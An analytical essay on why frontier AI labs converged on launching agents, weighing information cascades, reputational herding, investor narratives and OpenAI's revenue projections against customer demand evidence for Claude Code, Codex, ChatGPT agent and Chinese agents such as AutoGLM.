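Economists have shown that people can herd even when everyone reasons well. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone initially thinks there is a 51 percent chance that A is better. Each person also has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person with a tip for A happens to choose first.

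The second person sees that choice and infers that the first had a tip for A. That tip cancels out her own tip for B, so she falls back on the 51 percent and goes to A as well. Since she would have gone to A whatever her tip, the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All 100 people end up at A, although their tips together make it almost certain that B is better.

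In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) worked out how often a group goes wrong in this way. In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability p, and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

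Suppose that adopting is the right choice and that signals are right 70 percent of the time. The first two people can then act in three ways:

- Both adopt, with probability 0.595. Either both signals are right (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), or only the first is right and the coin tells the second person to follow (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105).
- Both reject, with probability 0.195, by the same reasoning (0.09 + 0.105).
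- They disagree, with probability 0.21, and the third person starts afresh.

Once the first two agree, a single opposing signal can't outweigh them, so the third person follows whatever her own signal, and so does everyone after her. That is an information cascade. Disagreement only restarts the process, so the group's chance of settling on the right choice is 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195). In general:

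P(correct) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)) = (0.7 × 1.7) / (2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.75

The group therefore settles on the wrong choice about 25 percent of the time, however many people join it. One person relying on a private signal would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so watching the others barely helps. If eleven people pooled their signals and followed the majority, they would be wrong about 8 percent of the time.

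A shared story can make a mistaken herd more likely by acting as a tie-breaker, like the 51 percent in Banerjee's example. Suppose the whole industry leans slightly towards agents, so a lab with evenly balanced evidence launches instead of tossing a coin. A single early launch is then enough to start the herd. If agents are a bad product, the chance that the labs settle on launching them rises from 25 percent to 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.3), or about 38 percent.

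The labs don't fit this model very well. Bikhchandani and colleagues looked for cases in which people learn from what others do rather than what they say, and gain nothing directly from conforming. But AI labs publish test results, and a rival's agent can change the value of a lab's own agent.

Cascades are also fragile. They rest on the information of the first few people, so a small amount of public news can end one. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a New Mexico village where the share of growers using a new hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947. The corn yielded three times as much as the old variety, but the villagers decided it tasted worse, and by 1949 only 3 percent still grew it. Early agents got many poor public reviews, yet the frontier labs kept rebuilding them. A cascade may explain the rush of research agents in the three weeks after OpenAI's launch,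 but it does not explain two years of investment well.

### Why managers might prefer to be wrong together

People also herd to protect their reputations. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argue that managers may ignore what they know and copy other managers' investments because they worry about how the job market will judge them. This can be rational for the manager even though it wastes resources.

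Suppose an executive privately thinks agents have a 30 percent chance of succeeding. If she launches one along with everyone else and agents fail, her reputation falls by 1 point. If she alone holds back, her reputation falls by 10 points if agents succeed and rises by 2 points for good judgement if they fail. Her expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points if she launches and 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 points if she holds back, so she launches even though she expects agents to fail.

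In Scharfstein and Stein's model, able managers tend to receive similar information, so a manager who agrees with others looks able. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on the paper, showed that managers in the model would usually herd even without this similarity. Devenow and Welch (1996) distinguish managers who "hide in the herd" to avoid being judged from those who "ride the herd" to prove their quality.

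Reputational herding is harder to test than the cascade, because executives rarely publish their doubts. Strong evidence would be something like an email in which a lab's leaders admitted that they expected their agent to fail but feared looking bad without one. The builders' accounts of Claude Code and Codex suggest otherwise, since they describe employees who liked the tools and wanted to release them. Reputational herding seems more likely among fund managers, who have to explain to their own investors why they missed a boom.

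### The year of agents

Sam Altman gave the best-known version of the story in *Reflections* (2025), where he wrote that "we may see" agents "join the workforce" during 2025 and make a real difference to what companies produce. Almost immediately, NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025), which dates the post to 6 January, dropped the "may" and reported that Altman had predicted agents "will" join the workforce.

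OpenAI launched Operator 17 days later, so Altman was partly describing his own company's plans. He also had a reason to keep investors interested. In the same post, he wrote that OpenAI had started with no idea it would need "such a crazy amount of capital".

On 3 February, he called agents the "next evolution beyond ChatGPT" at an event in Tokyo with SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, according to Axios' *OpenAI and SoftBank partner to push AGI and agents* (2025). *SoftBank and OpenAI deepen ties and launch new AI JV for Japan* (Wooden, 2025) quotes the companies' announcement that OpenAI's o1 models would "evolve into agents" that year. By then, many people in the industry were calling 2025 the year of agents.

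A year later, the venture capital firm Sequoia, an investor in OpenAI, gave the title to 2026. Sequoia's *2026* (2026) says that agents able to work for long periods are "functionally AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to figure things out. Its main example is a recruiting agent that spends 31 minutes searching conference talks and social media, narrows hundreds of candidates to one, and drafts her an email. Sequoia then extends a measured trend, in which the length of task that agents can handle doubles about every seven months, and concludes that agents should reliably do a day's expert work by 2028 and a century's by 2037.

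Sequoia admits in the essay that agents still lose track of what they are doing and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach, and that investors have no authority to define AGI. It also thanks Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, for reviewing drafts, so the investors' story and the labs' story were partly the work of the same people.

*Agents Over Bubbles*, published in March 2026 by the technology newsletter Stratechery, makes the strongest case that agents justify the industry's spending. It argues that early chatbots needed relatively little computing power to answer a question. Reasoning models needed more, and agents need still more, because they call a reasoning model many times, run other software, and are useful enough that people give them more work. One person can also direct several agents, so demand for computing power can rise sharply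 even if most people never use an agent.

Stratechery had accepted that AI might be a bubble and argued that bubbles could be good. It now argues that AI is not a bubble, because Claude Code and Codex began completing long tasks correctly in December 2025. It notes that people had already been talking about agents "for a while" by then, and concedes that confident denials of a bubble may be a sign of one.

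### What OpenAI told its investors

The best evidence linking agents to fundraising is a set of projections that OpenAI gave to current and potential investors. The Information first reported them on 23 April 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects New Products to Drive Revenue to $125 Billion in 2029* (2025). The table shows the figures, in billions of dollars, from The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion*.

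| Year | ChatGPT subscriptions | Agents | Free users and other new products | Total, including developer sales | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 | 3 | – | 13 | 23% |
| 2026 | 14 | 6 | 4 | 29 | 21% |
| 2027 | 24 | 10 | 8 | 54 | 19% |
| 2028 | 38 | 18 | 10 | 86 | 21% |
| 2029 | 50 | 28 | 25 | 125 | 22% |

OpenAI was promising investors billions of dollars from agents when Operator was three months old and available only to subscribers on its most expensive plan. The Decoder reports that OpenAI was considering charging $2,000 to $20,000 a month for some agents. Investors also had to accept that OpenAI would spend $46 billion more than it took in before breaking even in 2029.

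But agents always account for less than a quarter of the total, and their share doesn't grow. ChatGPT subscriptions contribute far more. If investors had forced OpenAI into agents, we might expect the plan to have centred on them.

The plan also changed. OpenAI needed a convincing source of growth, but it didn't have to be agents. By April 2026, OpenAI was telling investors to expect $100 billion a year from advertising by 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That would be about a third of the $284 billion in total revenue that The Information says OpenAI projected for 2030.

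Many people doubted the projections. Battelle Media's *How on earth will OpenAI hit 129 billion in four years* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had earned less than $4 billion in 2024. A forecaster interviewed in Gradient Flow's *OpenAI’s $125B Claim* called the 2029 figure "highly implausible in practice". A 2026 column in The Information urged OpenAI to stop publishing such distant forecasts and quoted the investor Jim Chanos's suggestion that they might be "just guesses". The same column gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13 billion, exactly the total in the table, so the forecast was right about its first year, although the total doesn't show how much came from agents.

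### An investor as a customer

SoftBank was an investor in OpenAI and also a large customer. In February 2025, it promised to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products across its own companies (SoftBank Group, 2025), which equals the total that OpenAI expected from agents that year. Some of SoftBank's money may not have been for agents, since the promise also covered ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions. But it shows how a company's forecast of demand for agents could come true with very little demand from anyone but its investors.

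Suppose an investor owns 10 percent of a company that the market values at 20 times its revenue. Each dollar the investor spends as a customer adds $20 to the company's value, and $2 of that belongs to the investor. The investor gains more on paper than the purchase cost, even if the product is useless, as long as other investors treat the dollar like any other revenue.

Gizmodo's *SoftBank Is Betting Billions That OpenAI’s Agents Will Automate Work* described SoftBank's deal with OpenAI as SoftBank paying to force its own companies to experiment with agents. But SoftBank may simply have believed in the product, and a large group of companies is a reasonable place to test it.

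The project moved slowly. SoftBank and OpenAI set up an equally owned company in Japan to sell the resulting system, Crystal intelligence. SoftBank announced the details in November 2025 (SoftBank, 2025). In February 2026, a year after the original promise, SoftBank was testing OpenAI's new business platform internally, and the partners were still "aiming for" a faster release to other Japanese companies (SoftBank, 2026).

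### Spending, shared investors and labels

Labs that have agreed to buy enormous amounts of computing power have a reason to sell products that use a lot of it. OpenAI once said it had committed more than $1.4 trillion to infrastructure, although by February 2026 it was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030 (Fortune, 2026). Agents are well suited to using this capacity. The investor Tomasz Tunguz told the Wall Street Journal (reprinted in Hindustan Times) that he has one conversation at a time with a chatbot but 15 to 50 at once with Anthropic's Cowork. As a result, he said, "they sell me a lot more inference", meaning computing power for running models.

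These commitments can't explain the first launches, because OpenAI made most of them in the autumn of 2025, after it had released Operator and Codex. They better explain why the labs promoted agents so heavily afterwards.

Some investors back more than one lab. Microsoft and Nvidia, which had both invested in OpenAI, agreed in November 2025 to invest in Anthropic as well. Both also sell computing power or the chips that provide it, so they benefit when agents become popular, whichever lab wins. They therefore have a reason to spread the shared story about agents, but less reason to push one lab to beat another, because one lab's gain may hurt another lab they have invested in. No known contract or board paper shows an investor demanding that a lab launch an agent.

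The shared story most visibly affected what companies called their products. In June 2025, the research firm Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell AI agents actually sold them. The others were mostly relabelling older assistants, chatbots and office automation, a practice Gartner called "agent washing". Relabelling explains much of the apparent convergence across the software industry, but not the convergence among frontier labs, whose agents could operate a browser or edit code.

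### Which came first, the story or the revenue?

The story came before the revenue. Altman made his forecast in January 2025, and OpenAI's projections were circulating by April. In March 2026, the Journal wrote that revenue from agents had grown from "virtually nothing" just over a year earlier. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year.

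This order doesn't show that the story caused the launches, because every new product has forecasts before it has revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI were also both developing coding agents by late 2024, before the 2025 slogan.

The timing partly fits one kind of herding. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) describes firms that put off a decision for a long time and then rush to act together without an obvious trigger. Developers could build crude agents with GPT-4 in 2023, but most labs waited until late 2024 or 2025. However, reasoning models arrived in between, and they were a fairly obvious trigger.

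### Chatbots in 2016 and the metaverse after 2021

Technology companies had converged on a shared expectation before. In March 2016, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented chatbots as the successor to apps, and two weeks later Facebook opened Messenger to them. Developers built about 100,000 Messenger bots within roughly a year. Most could follow a simple menu but failed when a user asked for anything unexpected, and by September 2016 the head of Messenger, David Marcus, was saying that people had overhyped them.

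Facebook was also testing an assistant called M, which could book restaurants and buy gifts, much as Operator later did. Human workers completed many of the requests, which made M too expensive to offer widely. Facebook closed it in January 2018. Other companies kept their bots for simple customer service or dropped them.

The metaverse was a much more expensive mistake. In October 2021, Facebook renamed itself Meta to show its commitment to shared virtual worlds. Microsoft announced virtual meeting spaces within a week, and Disney soon appointed an executive to lead its metaverse plans. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated in 2022 that the metaverse could be worth up to $5 trillion by 2030. But few people used these virtual worlds, and in March 2023 Disney shut its metaverse unit and Microsoft closed AltspaceVR, a virtual meeting service. Meta kept investing, and its division for headsets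 and virtual worlds lost more than $55 billion between 2021 and 2024, before the company moved more of its spending to smart glasses.

Rival companies can move into the same field at the same time even when they have real alternatives, as they did with the metaverse. Large companies entered within months of each other. Some later left, and leaving did Disney and Microsoft little visible harm. A shared expectation and plenty of money were enough to produce the launches.

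Investors and a shared story weren't enough to produce customers. If agents had been like the metaverse, we would expect few people to use them and then the labs to give up on them together. Instead, the labs replaced Operator and Project Mariner with new agents, and sales of coding agents grew quickly. The labs' persistence alone proves little, though, because Meta could afford to persist for years without much demand, and so could labs with generous investors.

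The chatbots of 2016 fell short of expectations, but ChatGPT became a huge success six years later, once language models had improved. A shared story that fails at first may therefore have been premature, though its later success doesn't show that the first companies were right to launch when they did.

### Is the inevitability manufactured?

Some critics think that claims of inevitability help bring about what they predict. The Substack writer jodi7768 argues in *The inevitability fetish* that when technology leaders make such claims, they are "essential to their fundraising", because the leaders are asking for billions to develop something whose uses don't yet exist. In this view, if they stopped saying AI was inevitable, they would have less money to build it, and it would be less likely to be built. The essay also quotes The Convivial Society, a newsletter on technology and culture, as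 saying that every assertion of inevitability serves an agenda.

New Polity's *The Inevitable* asks why companies spend so much on marketing new technologies if people are bound to adopt them. This is a fair question for anyone who claims that marketing makes no difference, but a company can believe that agents are certain to succeed and still advertise so that customers choose its agents over competitors'.

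A reader of jodi7768's essay objected that agents can't be just a story for investors, because one developer built OpenClaw. However, he relied on models that other people had paid to train.

Investors can also reply that an expectation isn't false just because someone profits from it. Stratechery's argument depends on whether Claude Code and Codex do the work, which anyone who uses them can check. Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discoveries, coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe it will fail and withdraw their money. Belief in agents could similarly lead to funding, laboratories and launches, but it couldn't make an agent able to fix a bug.

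Investors' money could make agents cheap to use, however. The Journal reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were charging far less than their agents cost to run, and that some plans priced at $200 a month included about $1,000 worth of use. Ride-hailing companies once sold rides at a loss in the same way to drive out competitors. Some of the revenue that seems to confirm the investors' story therefore depends on their money. That revenue will be stronger evidence for the story if customers keep paying once prices cover the cost.

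## Did customers want the agents once they were launched?

Customers' behavior after the launches helps to separate competitive necessity from herding. Herding can fill a market with products that few people keep using, whereas necessity requires customers to want agents enough to leave a lab that doesn't offer a good one. By December 2026, companies were spending billions of dollars on coding agents, but most of ChatGPT agent's users had stopped using it within months. There is much less evidence that a lab without an agent would have lost its existing customers.

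A failed agent is more informative than a successful one. If few customers want a product, a lab can't lose many of them by not selling it. Success doesn't rule out herding, because labs that copy each other sometimes happen to choose a good product.

### The decline of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 inside an app that about 680 million people were using each week. According to The Information, the agent had four million weekly users at its peak, around its launch, or about 11 percent of the 35 million people then paying for ChatGPT. A few months later it had fewer than one million. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion. The user figures come from one unnamed person who knew about the project, and OpenAI hasn't published its own.

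The agent also missed some internal goals, including use by 10 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users. If that meant all 680 million users, the goal was unreachable at launch, because only paying customers, about 5 percent of the total, could use the agent. If it meant paying customers only, usage reached the goal at its peak and then fell far below it.

The same person said that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that uses a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some customers didn't know the agent existed, and that it had problems with speed, reliability and security. The name was confusing, since ChatGPT could already browse the web and write code without the agent. OpenAI turned to narrower agents such as Shopping Research, which recommends products. Their purpose is clearer to users, and they are easier to make reliable.

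Most customers who tried the agent stopped using it, even though they had already paid for it as part of their subscription. Some of that decline is normal after a launch, because curious people try a new product once.

The failure of ChatGPT's computer-use agent doesn't seem to have hurt ChatGPT. ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) gives a press estimate of about 35 million paying users in mid-2025 and OpenAI's own figure of more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026. ChatGPT therefore gained millions of paying customers while most of them ignored the agent. This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI didn't need it to keep paying customers in 2025.

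### The growth of Claude Code and Codex

Coding agents did far better. The best-known figure is Anthropic's statement in February 2026 that Claude Code had a revenue run rate of $2.5 billion. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, not revenue booked over a year. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters Breakingviews column that gives Anthropic's method, citing an unnamed source:

run rate = 13 × usage sales in the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscriptions

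With $100 million of usage sales and $50 million of subscriptions, for example, the run rate would be $1.9 billion. This treats one busy month as typical of a whole year, so a fast-growing company's run rate can be much higher than its revenue. Anthropic's total run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to a regulatory filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, according to the investor research site Sacra.

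Later figures for Claude Code alone are estimates. TMTPost's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* explains that the data firm TickerTrends starts from Anthropic's February figure and extrapolates using its own data. Its estimate for Codex is even weaker, because OpenAI has published no revenue for Codex. TickerTrends estimates OpenAI's revenue from businesses and assumes that 45 percent comes from Codex. Because that share is fixed, the growth it reports for Codex is the same as the growth in its estimate of OpenAI's total business revenue.

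| Date in 2026 | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Code: run rate of $2.5 billion | Anthropic |
| June | Claude Code: run rate above $14 billion | TickerTrends, as an estimate |
| 10 August | Claude Code: run rate of $15.1 billion | TickerTrends, as an estimate |
| 2 June | Codex: over 5 million weekly users | OpenAI |
| 21 July | Codex and ChatGPT Work: about 10 million weekly users | OpenAI |
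| August | Coding and work agents: about 20 million weekly users | OpenAI's internal data, obtained by CNBC |

None of the figures above is audited, but the growth is too large for measurement error to explain. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The prospectus is a better source than a company's announcement because American companies must include audited annual accounts when they sell shares to the public. But these totals cover everything Anthropic sells, including access to Claude for other companies' coding tools.

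Some evidence also comes from outside the labs. In *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5*, Zvi quotes an analyst's estimate from early 2026 that Claude Code was writing 4 percent of public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub. The estimate counts only commits labeled as Claude Code's.

Codex had a much slower start than Claude Code. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026) puts it at about 600,000 weekly users in early 2026, after most of a year on the market. OpenAI had treated it as a research project and promoted it little, and it worked poorly on Windows. Use grew after OpenAI released a desktop app and a better model in February. By June, about 20 percent of users were doing office work other than programming, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Being a coding agent from a famous lab wasn't enough to attract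 many programmers in Codex's first year.

### Did customers stay?

User counts don't show whether the same people came back. Anthropic's prospectus gives a closer measure, net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that it was about 900 percent in September 2026, so for every $100 the group had spent a year earlier, it was spending about $900.

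This rate measures revenue, not how many customers stayed. If ten customers each spent $100, and then nine left while the tenth raised its spending to $9,000, the rate would also be 900 percent. Such an extreme case is unlikely at Anthropic, because the number of customers bringing in at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. But its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue.

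The best evidence of lasting demand comes from customers who kept using agents as costs rose, because low prices and curiosity can't easily explain their behavior. TMTPost cites reporting by The Information on more than 200 companies tracked by a firm called Weave. In the first half of 2026, the cost of Claude Code per user more than doubled at these companies, yet the number of active users tripled. Many engineers were reluctant to switch despite the higher cost.

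### Subsidies, mandates and changed definitions

Anthropic's accounts are partial evidence against the objection that agents sold well only because investors' money kept prices low. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid for what they used, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), so most of the money didn't come from cheap flat-rate subscriptions. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports an operating profit of just under $1 billion in the second quarter. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, or 3 percent of revenue. Customers' payments therefore roughly covered the cost of running the company, although its subscriptions may still have lost money.

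The objection is more serious for Codex. Freedom Bunker cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's operating loss was about $13.5 billion in the third quarter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) notes that Altman repeatedly reset customers' usage limits to encourage adoption. Some of the users OpenAI counted that summer may also have been using the free months it gave businesses for switching to Codex.

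In November, OpenAI admitted that it had been undercounting how much customers used its new GPT-6.2 models in Codex. Once it corrected the mistake, customers used up their quota 40 percent faster with the larger model, and some complained of a disguised price rise, according to Clubic's *OpenAI corrige une erreur et réduit votre quota Codex avec GPT-6.2*. OpenAI gave customers a free quota reset to compensate.

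Some of the customers were also spending investors' money. The corporate card company Ramp found that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports that this group consists largely of companies backed by venture capital. In October 2026, the median company in this group spent about $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median company overall spent $16.32. A fall in venture funding could therefore cut spending on agents even if programmers liked them as much as before.

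Employers can also push staff to use agents. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that five of the 58 business customers Anthropic's economists interviewed said they had pushed out staff who refused to use AI tools, though the sample wasn't representative. For a while, some companies also encouraged "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible in the hope of finding uses for it. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI companies count to measure use.

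When an employer mandates an agent, the demand is still real because the employer is the customer, but the number of users is a poor guide to what employees would choose. Mandates can also work against a lab. Hindustan Times reports that Meta and Microsoft, which had spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology, later pushed their staff towards tools developed in-house. By the autumn, many companies were limiting what their engineers spent.

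OpenAI also changed whom it counted as a user. In June it counted weekly users of Codex, and in July it counted users of Codex and ChatGPT Work together. In August, the head of Codex said Codex had passed 20 million users, but CNBC's figure of about 20 million covered all of OpenAI's coding and work agents. By then OpenAI had put Codex and Work inside the ChatGPT desktop app, where existing subscribers could try them at no extra charge. The combined count therefore included people who tried Work once that week as well as programmers who used Codex all day.

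In December 2026, OpenAI announced more than 100 million paying ChatGPT users, counting consumers and businesses together. In February it had reported more than 50 million consumers and more than nine million business users separately, so the comparable earlier total is about 59 million. These figures don't measure how many users used an agent.

### Did a lab lose business without a coding agent?

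OpenAI, the usual example of a lab that lost business to a rival's coding agent, was already selling Codex when Anthropic overtook it. Its experience therefore shows only that a lab can lose business by having a weaker agent, and not what would happen to a lab without one.

Programmers quickly adopted the agent they preferred. Every's *OpenAI Has Some Catching Up to Do* (2026) describes a January 2026 dinner for about 20 founders, where almost all the programmers mainly used Claude Code with Opus 4.5, Anthropic's new model. A month earlier, the author writes, the room would have been split between several tools, including OpenAI's. These programmers had access to Codex and preferred Claude Code, so the quality of the model or product must have mattered more than whether a lab sold an agent.

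Ramp's data covers many more businesses. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the share of companies on Ramp that paid Anthropic rose from 16.6 percent to 44.8 percent. The share that paid OpenAI was 40.6 percent in both months, so Anthropic's gain did not come from a net loss of customers at OpenAI. Many companies paid for both, and others were buying AI for the first time.

OpenAI did fall behind Anthropic in revenue. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's run rate was over $20 billion and Anthropic's was about $9 billion. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI's was over $40 billion and Anthropic's was over $65 billion. TMTPost warns that these figures aren't strictly comparable because the two companies treat sales through cloud providers differently. But OpenAI's run rate roughly doubled in those seven months, so it's hard to describe falling behind as a threat to its survival.

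Someone who thinks the launches were necessary could reasonably reply that OpenAI would have done much worse without Codex, and that a company losing billions of dollars a quarter has to keep investors as well as customers. In December 2026, according to the Financial Times report cited by Freedom Bunker, OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion after cutting its target from $30 billion, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's stock market listing. But investors had other reasons to be cautious, including the size of OpenAI's losses.

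Ramp's figures also have limits. Benaich explains in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) that Ramp counts any payment for an AI product during the month, and only among American businesses in its own records. A company with one chat subscription counts the same as one that runs thousands of coding agents. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Alphabet's, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, and Ramp may not record those purchases as payments to Anthropic. Several of Ramp's investors have also invested in Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). Kharazian himself questions in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* how useful the measure still is, now that many companies pay for several models.

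### OpenAI's recovery in autumn 2026

OpenAI regained some ground after refocusing on coding and business customers. Daily use of Codex rose tenfold between early August and late October, according to Hindustan Times. In September, OpenAI's share of companies on Ramp rose by 1.1 percentage points and Anthropic's by 0.25, which narrowed Anthropic's lead to 3.2 points. But in October, OpenAI's share didn't change and Anthropic's lead went back up to 4.2 points.

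Several of the reasons for OpenAI's gains had little to do with which company had an agent. Mint reports that Anthropic had outages in the spring because it lacked computing power, that some customers disliked the restrictions on its Fable 5 model, and that businesses were turning to cheaper models to control costs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi adds that people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He expected Anthropic to recover with Opus 5.5.

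Few customers are locked in to one provider. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) points out that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract, and IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* reports that more businesses than ever regularly move between providers. A lab with a weak product can therefore lose customers quickly, but it can also win them back more easily, so a lab that waited six months to launch an agent might not have lost them for good.

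SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched its general work agent, Grok Bot, in August 2026, seven months after Anthropic previewed Cowork. The launch went well despite being late. The share of companies on Ramp that paid SpaceXAI rose from 2.8 percent in July to 6.3 percent in October. SpaceXAI also had a coding product and a lot of computing power, so a smaller lab might not have been able to do the same.

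### Which kinds of agent did customers want?

Coding agents have the strongest case for lasting demand. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. By then, a lab that wanted to sell to programmers almost certainly needed a coding agent. But this demand was much less obvious in early 2025, when the labs launched their first coding agents. It also doesn't show that a lab had to compete for programmers.

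Customers showed little interest in computer-use agents as separate products. Companies had proposed shopping as one of the agents' main uses, but buying through ChatGPT didn't catch on either. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025 to let people buy products without leaving the chat, then scaled it back in March 2026. Freedom Bunker cites people involved who said it hadn't increased sales. Computer use may be more valuable as part of another product, since ChatGPT Work relies on it to operate desktop software.

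Demand for research agents is harder to judge because the labs include them in general chat subscriptions. People may use them often, but subscription revenue doesn't show whether anyone would pay for them separately or switch providers to get them.

It is too early to tell whether customers want general work agents. Customer service teams' share of the spending that Ramp could classify rose from 0.8 percent in June 2026 to 13.3 percent in October, but Kharazian thinks some of that spending may be for chatbots. Grok Bot grew from fewer than 100,000 daily users in early September to more than 600,000 by late October, according to outside estimates. Musk then said that the cost of serving it was "unsustainably high relative to revenue". OpenAI opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers only in December, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн*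 (2026).

There is also little sign yet that businesses leave agents to work alone for days. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reasons that such agents would work through weekends. Sunday would account for 14.3 percent of AI use if use were spread evenly over the week, but its share fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5 percent share of ordinary card purchases. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

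We can turn this into a rough estimate. If a fraction *a* of use runs evenly all week and the rest follows card purchases, then:

Sunday's share = 14.3*a* + 6.5(1 − *a*)

A share of 9.8 percent gives *a* = 0.42, and 6.3 percent gives roughly zero. That would mean autonomous agents did about two-fifths of the work in late 2025 and none a year later, which is hard to believe because agents improved so much in that time. More likely, early users included many start-up staff who worked weekends, and companies with ordinary hours joined later. An agent that finishes its work within an hour would also follow its user's working week. The figures are therefore better evidence that people still direct agents than that customers don't find agents useful.

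## Do Chinese agent products count as independent evidence?

Chinese companies launched agents at about the same time as American ones, but most of their products are weak evidence that agents were inevitable. The best independent evidence is AutoGLM, an agent for phones and web browsers that the Beijing company Zhipu already had working when Anthropic announced computer use. Many later Chinese agents ran on American models or on the same open-source program, OpenClaw.

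China is still the most useful comparison, because many of the conditions that might have produced agents in the United States were different there. Chinese labs have different regulators and investors, and American export controls limit the chips they can buy. In *China OS vs. America OS (2026 version)*, afraw (2026) quotes a friend who considers the city governments of Shanghai, Beijing and Hangzhou the equivalent of Silicon Valley's big venture capital firms, although afraw admits to being deliberately provocative.

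OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their products in mainland China, so OpenAI's Operator could hardly have taken a Chinese lab's customers there. If Chinese labs had to launch agents, the pressure came mostly from one another.

However, Chinese and American researchers read the same papers. *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* (2025), a survey of agents that operate phones, cites work from both countries going back to 2022. Chinese products can therefore help show whether the development of agents depended on American investors or customers, but not whether it depended on shared research.

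### AutoGLM

In autumn 2024, *AutoGLM* (Liu, Qin and colleagues) described an agent that could order a coconut latte through the Chinese delivery app Meituan. In another demonstration, a user asked it to book a table on OpenTable for 23 October 2024, the day after Anthropic announced computer use. The request must have been made by that date, so Zhipu already had a working agent, which it couldn't have built in the day since Anthropic's announcement.

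Zhipu had also worked on agents before AutoGLM. With researchers at Tsinghua University, it had developed AutoWebGLM, which operated web pages, and CogAgent, which read screens. AutoGLM used Zhipu's own family of models.

AutoGLM divides each action between a planner and a grounder. The planner might choose to click "the 'Submit' button on the bottom right", and the grounder would then find that button's coordinates on the screen. Liu and colleagues found that models were better at planning than at finding the right place to click. When they gave an older OpenAI model a separate grounder, its success rate on a set of web tasks rose from 18.8 to 36.4 percent.

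To improve the planning, Zhipu first trained a small model on about 1,000 demonstrations, after which it completed 22.4 percent of the web tasks. Zhipu then used reinforcement learning. Whenever the model failed a task, the system wrote easier and harder versions of it, a second model filtered them, and the agent practised on those that remained. AutoGLM eventually reached 55.2 percent, compared with 18.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but it had an advantage because Zhipu had trained it in the test environment.

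AutoGLM completed 89.7 percent of common tasks in seven Chinese apps on real phones. Its Android version was open only to invited testers, but anyone could install its browser plugin. Judged by public availability, Zhipu had an agent product before Google or OpenAI did.

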